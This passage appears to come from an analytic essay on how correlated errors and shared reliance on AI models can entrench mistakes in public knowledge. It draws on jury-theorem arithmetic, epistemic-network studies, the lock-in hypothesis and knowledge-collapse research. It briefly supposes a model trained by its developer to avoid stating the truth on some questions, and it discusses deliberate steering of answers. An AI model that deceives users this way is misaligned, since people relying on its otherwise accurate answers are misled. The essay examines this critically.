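Adding more people wouldn't help. If a share c of a very large group copies a mistaken model, the share of correct answers is 0.6 × (1 − c). This falls below one half once c exceeds one sixth, so the majority is then wrong whenever the model is. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if each person copies an equally competent opinion leader with probability π, the correlation between any two people's votes is π². Copying one time in five produces a correlation of only 0.04, which would be easy to overlook. According to *Odds Law*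 (2026), a group whose votes correlate at 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters, even if it has a thousand members.

The results change with the accuracy of the model:

| Model's chance of being right | Nobody copies | 20 copy | 40 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 73% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.3% | 99% |
| 0% (trained never to state the true answer) | 98% | 33% | Under 0.01% |

Copying helps when the model is right 99% of the time. When the model never states the true answer, 20 copiers are enough to make the majority wrong about two-thirds of the time. The last two rows can describe the same model, if it answers 99 questions in 100 correctly and its developer has trained it to avoid the truth on the remaining one. People have good reason to copy such a model, and their experience with the other 99 questions doesn't help them recognize the one on which they shouldn't.

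The example leaves out most of what Mill valued in discussion. People vote once and never argue, so someone with decisive evidence counts for one vote in 101, when in real life that person might persuade the others. The 98% starting point is also too high, because people were never fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people who never influence each other share evidence, concepts and methods, which can mislead them all at once. Influence is also not always harmful. Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* argues that having an opinion leader does not by itself rule out independence. Finally, the theorem gives the chance of a mistake at one moment, not how long the mistake will last.

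### When researchers stop testing an idea

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman examined how mistakes can become permanent. In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an established one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only two of them test the new one.

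The new treatment really is better, but both tests give mildly discouraging results, of a kind that is 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. Once all four researchers have seen both results, even the most optimistic one's confidence falls from 66% to

(0.66 × 0.4²) / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.46

Everyone goes back to the old treatment. Work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. The probability of this bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only their own result, they would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another test.

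Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times each. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results found the better treatment less often than groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results. When the fully connected groups succeeded, they were faster.

Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach biopsies, and for decades few researchers pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Historians have questioned how much of the delay Palmer's study caused.

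Zollman's result is also less general than it first appeared. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) notes that he made the two treatments almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, the advantage of limited communication shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 53%. The paper concludes that cutting communication is generally bad advice, but that a temporary variety of opinions improves inquiry. Variety can also last too long, and in a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warned that limited information combined with stubborn opinions produces worse results than either alone.

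A shared model could make people agree too early by giving everyone the same summary of the evidence. This is fairly unlikely to end the debate over the pay gap for good, because many economists study it with large data sets, and Rosenstock and her coauthors found the effect only in small groups with little data. The danger is greater for obscure questions that only a handful of people study, especially if they stop gathering evidence because a model seems to have answered them.

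### Opinions that come back as evidence

Zollman's researchers got their evidence from patients, whereas Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when a model learns from its users' opinions while the users learn from the model. Someone might tell a chatbot that discrimination explains little of the pay gap. The next version trains on many such conversations and repeats the opinion. The user takes this as independent confirmation, even though the opinion came partly from them.

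In the mathematical version, one AI system exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people, who also receive noisy but unbiased evidence at every step. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the loop amplifies itself, and the group is certain to settle on a false value despite the evidence. Otherwise it reaches the truth. With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1.

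The weights probably fall as the group grows, as Qiu, He and colleagues acknowledge, so lock-in may not be almost inevitable in a country of millions, even though the formula seems to imply that it is. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that people never realize the AI has been learning from them.

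Qiu, He and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted another copy of the model, called the "authority", which summarized all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. But no new evidence entered the simulation, and language models may give up their opinions more easily than people do.

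The only observations of real users come from nearly 838,000 conversations on a website that gave free access to ChatGPT for about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to decline at each of the three switches to a newer version of GPT that the researchers could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Users may have discovered what each new version was good for, and a narrower range of topics does not show that they held more false beliefs.

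### When fewer people look for themselves

Even a model that never learns from its users could narrow what people know. Peterson (2025) argues in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* that language models tend to give answers from the center of the range of human knowledge. The Decoder quotes his example of a model that answers "monetary policy" when asked what causes inflation. That answer leaves out the other causes, though it isn't false.

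Peterson's evidence is a simulation in which people can pay full price to sample from the whole range of the truth or use a cheaper AI that omits the extremes. Public beliefs are based on the 100 most recent samples. In his default setting, making the AI 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. Nobody has measured such an effect in a real population.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that accurate advice can do damage too. Someone who works out how to invest their savings also learns about finance in general, and a little of that knowledge becomes available to others. With good AI advice, people make better decisions with less effort but contribute less to shared knowledge. In the paper's model, if people readily reduce their effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

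This is a theorem about an imagined economy. As evidence that real contributions are declining, the economists cite studies that found less activity on the programming site Stack Overflow as people turned to chatbots, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Neither finding shows that people know less. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but objects that the collapse depends on how far people reduce their effort, which the economists did not measure. It also doubts their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly address this doubt with an extension in which AI-generated data keeps knowledge from disappearing entirely.

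In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) repeatedly trained very small language models on the models' own output and tested how well they predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. A single model trained on all the output did best for the first few rounds and then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, a group of four models, each trained on a quarter of the pooled output, did best on average. Variety still helped when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the output with original text in each round. They did not track whether any particular false claim survived.

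Outside the laboratory, models also learn from text by people who have used models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, but its substance came from the model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results narrow the range of what gets written in a similar way, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

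### Different companies, similar mistakes

Rival models could interrupt these loops if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice exams. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of results (71 models, 14,042 questions), compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set (349 models), the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

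*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

The 98.4% figure is somewhat inflated, because one of 15 models may guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that they were almost never all wrong on multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write their own answers to a set of the same science questions, they were sometimes all wrong. People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, so the second result is probably closer to ordinary use.

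*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between open-weight models (models anyone can download) from different families. It then calculated how often a majority vote would be wrong in an idealized committee with an unlimited number of models. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time for most of the measured correlations.

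*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This probably overstates how much the models had in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A surprising event therefore gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two people who guessed at random near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources.

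Spiro also looked for the models' influence on people by comparing human forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. With only 179 questions, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. The human forecasters were far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

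Researchers disagree about how similar models are in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models produce strikingly similar text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-analyzed the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They found that much of the similarity comes from the models answering the same question, though some remained after a fairer comparison. On contested political questions, however, the Washington Post's test found large differences between models.

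### How much competition helps

Defenders of the current market can point to this political variety. Someone who dislikes GPT's answer can ask Gemini or Grok, download an open-weight model, or tell a chatbot to argue the other side, so no developer can impose a conclusion on everyone.

The jury example gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose that of the 40 people who copy a model, 20 use one model and 20 use another. If both models are right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the group is right about 81% of the time, up from 60%. If the correlation between the models' correctness is 0.5, the figure falls to about 71%. If the two models always make the same mistakes, it falls back to 60%, even if the companies compete fiercely.

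Competition should therefore work best against deliberate steering by one company, because its rivals have no reason to copy the omission and some reason to publicize it. It works less well against unintended mistakes, because developers train on much of the same web text, and results from Kim and colleagues suggest that pursuing accuracy makes the remaining mistakes more alike. A few companies also supply most of the models people use, which, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), concentrates power over which knowledge reaches the public.

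Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against steering, because people can keep a copy that no developer or government can change. Outsiders can also undo steering by retraining a model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. But an open model trained on the same flawed text as other models will repeat the same flaws. User settings are easier to use than a downloaded model, but they help only people who think to ask for something different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produces more varied answers.

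### What a common standard would change

Suppose four vendors each decide separately whether an answer about the pay gap should mention discrimination, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly leaving it out. All four will leave it out only once in 10,000 cases (0.1^4). If they all follow one government standard that has the same 10% chance of error, all four will leave it out in one case out of ten.

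The average number of vendors making the mistake is 0.4 with or without the standard. With the standard, however, all four vendors make the mistake together, so none is left to contradict the others. If officials were wrong only 1% of the time, the average number of mistakes would fall by 90%, but all four vendors would still be wrong together 100 times as often as when they decided separately.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of people who learn from each other and from AI. When a single global AI system replaces several local ones that specialize in different topics, people learn less about at least one topic. A local system's mistakes stay mostly within its own topic, while a global system can spread mistakes about one topic to others. The result applies to federal rules only by analogy,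 since a purchasing standard does not pool anyone's beliefs.

The danger comes from standards that dictate conclusions. A rule that models must acknowledge uncertainty, like the main duty in GSA's final clause, leaves vendors free to reach different answers. The government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could narrow answers more if every vendor tuned its model to pass the same test. So far there is no sign of this. The Post found the wide range of political answers three months after the deadline for agencies to adopt the federal principles. In China, where the rules dictate conclusions, DeepSeek's and Baidu's models both refuse many political questions that foreign models answer.

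### Remedies for mistakes that models share

One proposal is to offer people several models with disclosed viewpoints. This suits disputes about values, but if a progressive and a conservative model repeat the same factual mistake, their agreement will make the mistake more convincing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews evidence that advice from several sources helps most when the sources are independent, and that people may suppress their own judgment to follow a majority. The Colombian results suggest a better design, which would show the minority answer and the reasons for it instead of counting votes.

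User-adjustable models cost less, since one model can argue many positions. Qiu, He and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each user may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), by Collins and colleagues, describes a more encouraging simulation based on Rogers' paradox, in which copying is easier than learning but leaves a population no better off because fewer people learn for themselves. The simulated people escaped the paradox when they could override the AI and relearn after copying had failed. That depends on noticing the failure, and someone who reads a mistaken answer about the pay gap usually gets no signal like the crash that tells a programmer the copied code is wrong.

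Published rules would expose deliberate steering across the whole market. If five developers had all told their raters to mark down the same explanation, critics could see the pattern and challenge all five at once. But the rules would not reveal mistakes that came from the training text.

Of these remedies, only outside audits can find an unplanned mistake that every model makes. But the auditors need something other than another model to check answers against. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models less accurate than itself. Audits based on new research by people would cost more than automated ones, but they are the best protection against correlated error. Published rules are a useful supplement against steering.

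All of this assumes that people keep producing evidence independently of the models. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, better ways to share and pool human knowledge always made people better off, and deliberately making AI advice less precise could prevent collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls the second idea politically and commercially unworkable in most cases, and customers do seem unlikely to pay for a worse AI model.

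### Measuring how long a mistake lasts

None of these studies measures how long a real mistake persists. Researchers could list several hundred widely accepted claims that were eventually overturned by new evidence, such as findings from retracted papers or official statistics that agencies later revised. They could then record how long chatbots, newspapers, encyclopedias and textbooks each kept repeating them. This comparison would require an archive of each model version's answers, which somebody has to start early because developers withdraw old versions.

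If chatbots dropped false claims sooner than textbooks did, the fear that ordinary mistakes will last would be hard to justify. If mistakes shared by all the models lasted longer than mistakes made by only some, correlated error would be a likely cause. The researchers should analyze deliberately steered answers separately, because a developer that wants a mistake in its model has little reason to correct it quickly.

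Measuring the effect on people's beliefs would take an experiment. Developers could give randomly chosen users a new model version several months later than everyone else and track both groups' opinions over years. This would separate the effect of the version from everything else that changed. For forecasters, Spiro estimates that about 500 questions open before and after a change would be enough to detect an influence as small as the one in the Metaculus data.

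Researchers could also count new studies and data sets on questions where models agree and on questions where they don't. If the counts fell only where models agree, that would suggest people had stopped testing the accepted answer, as in Zollman's example. To isolate the effect of a government standard, researchers could measure how much answers vary among federal vendors and among companies that sell nothing to the government, before and after the standard takes effect.
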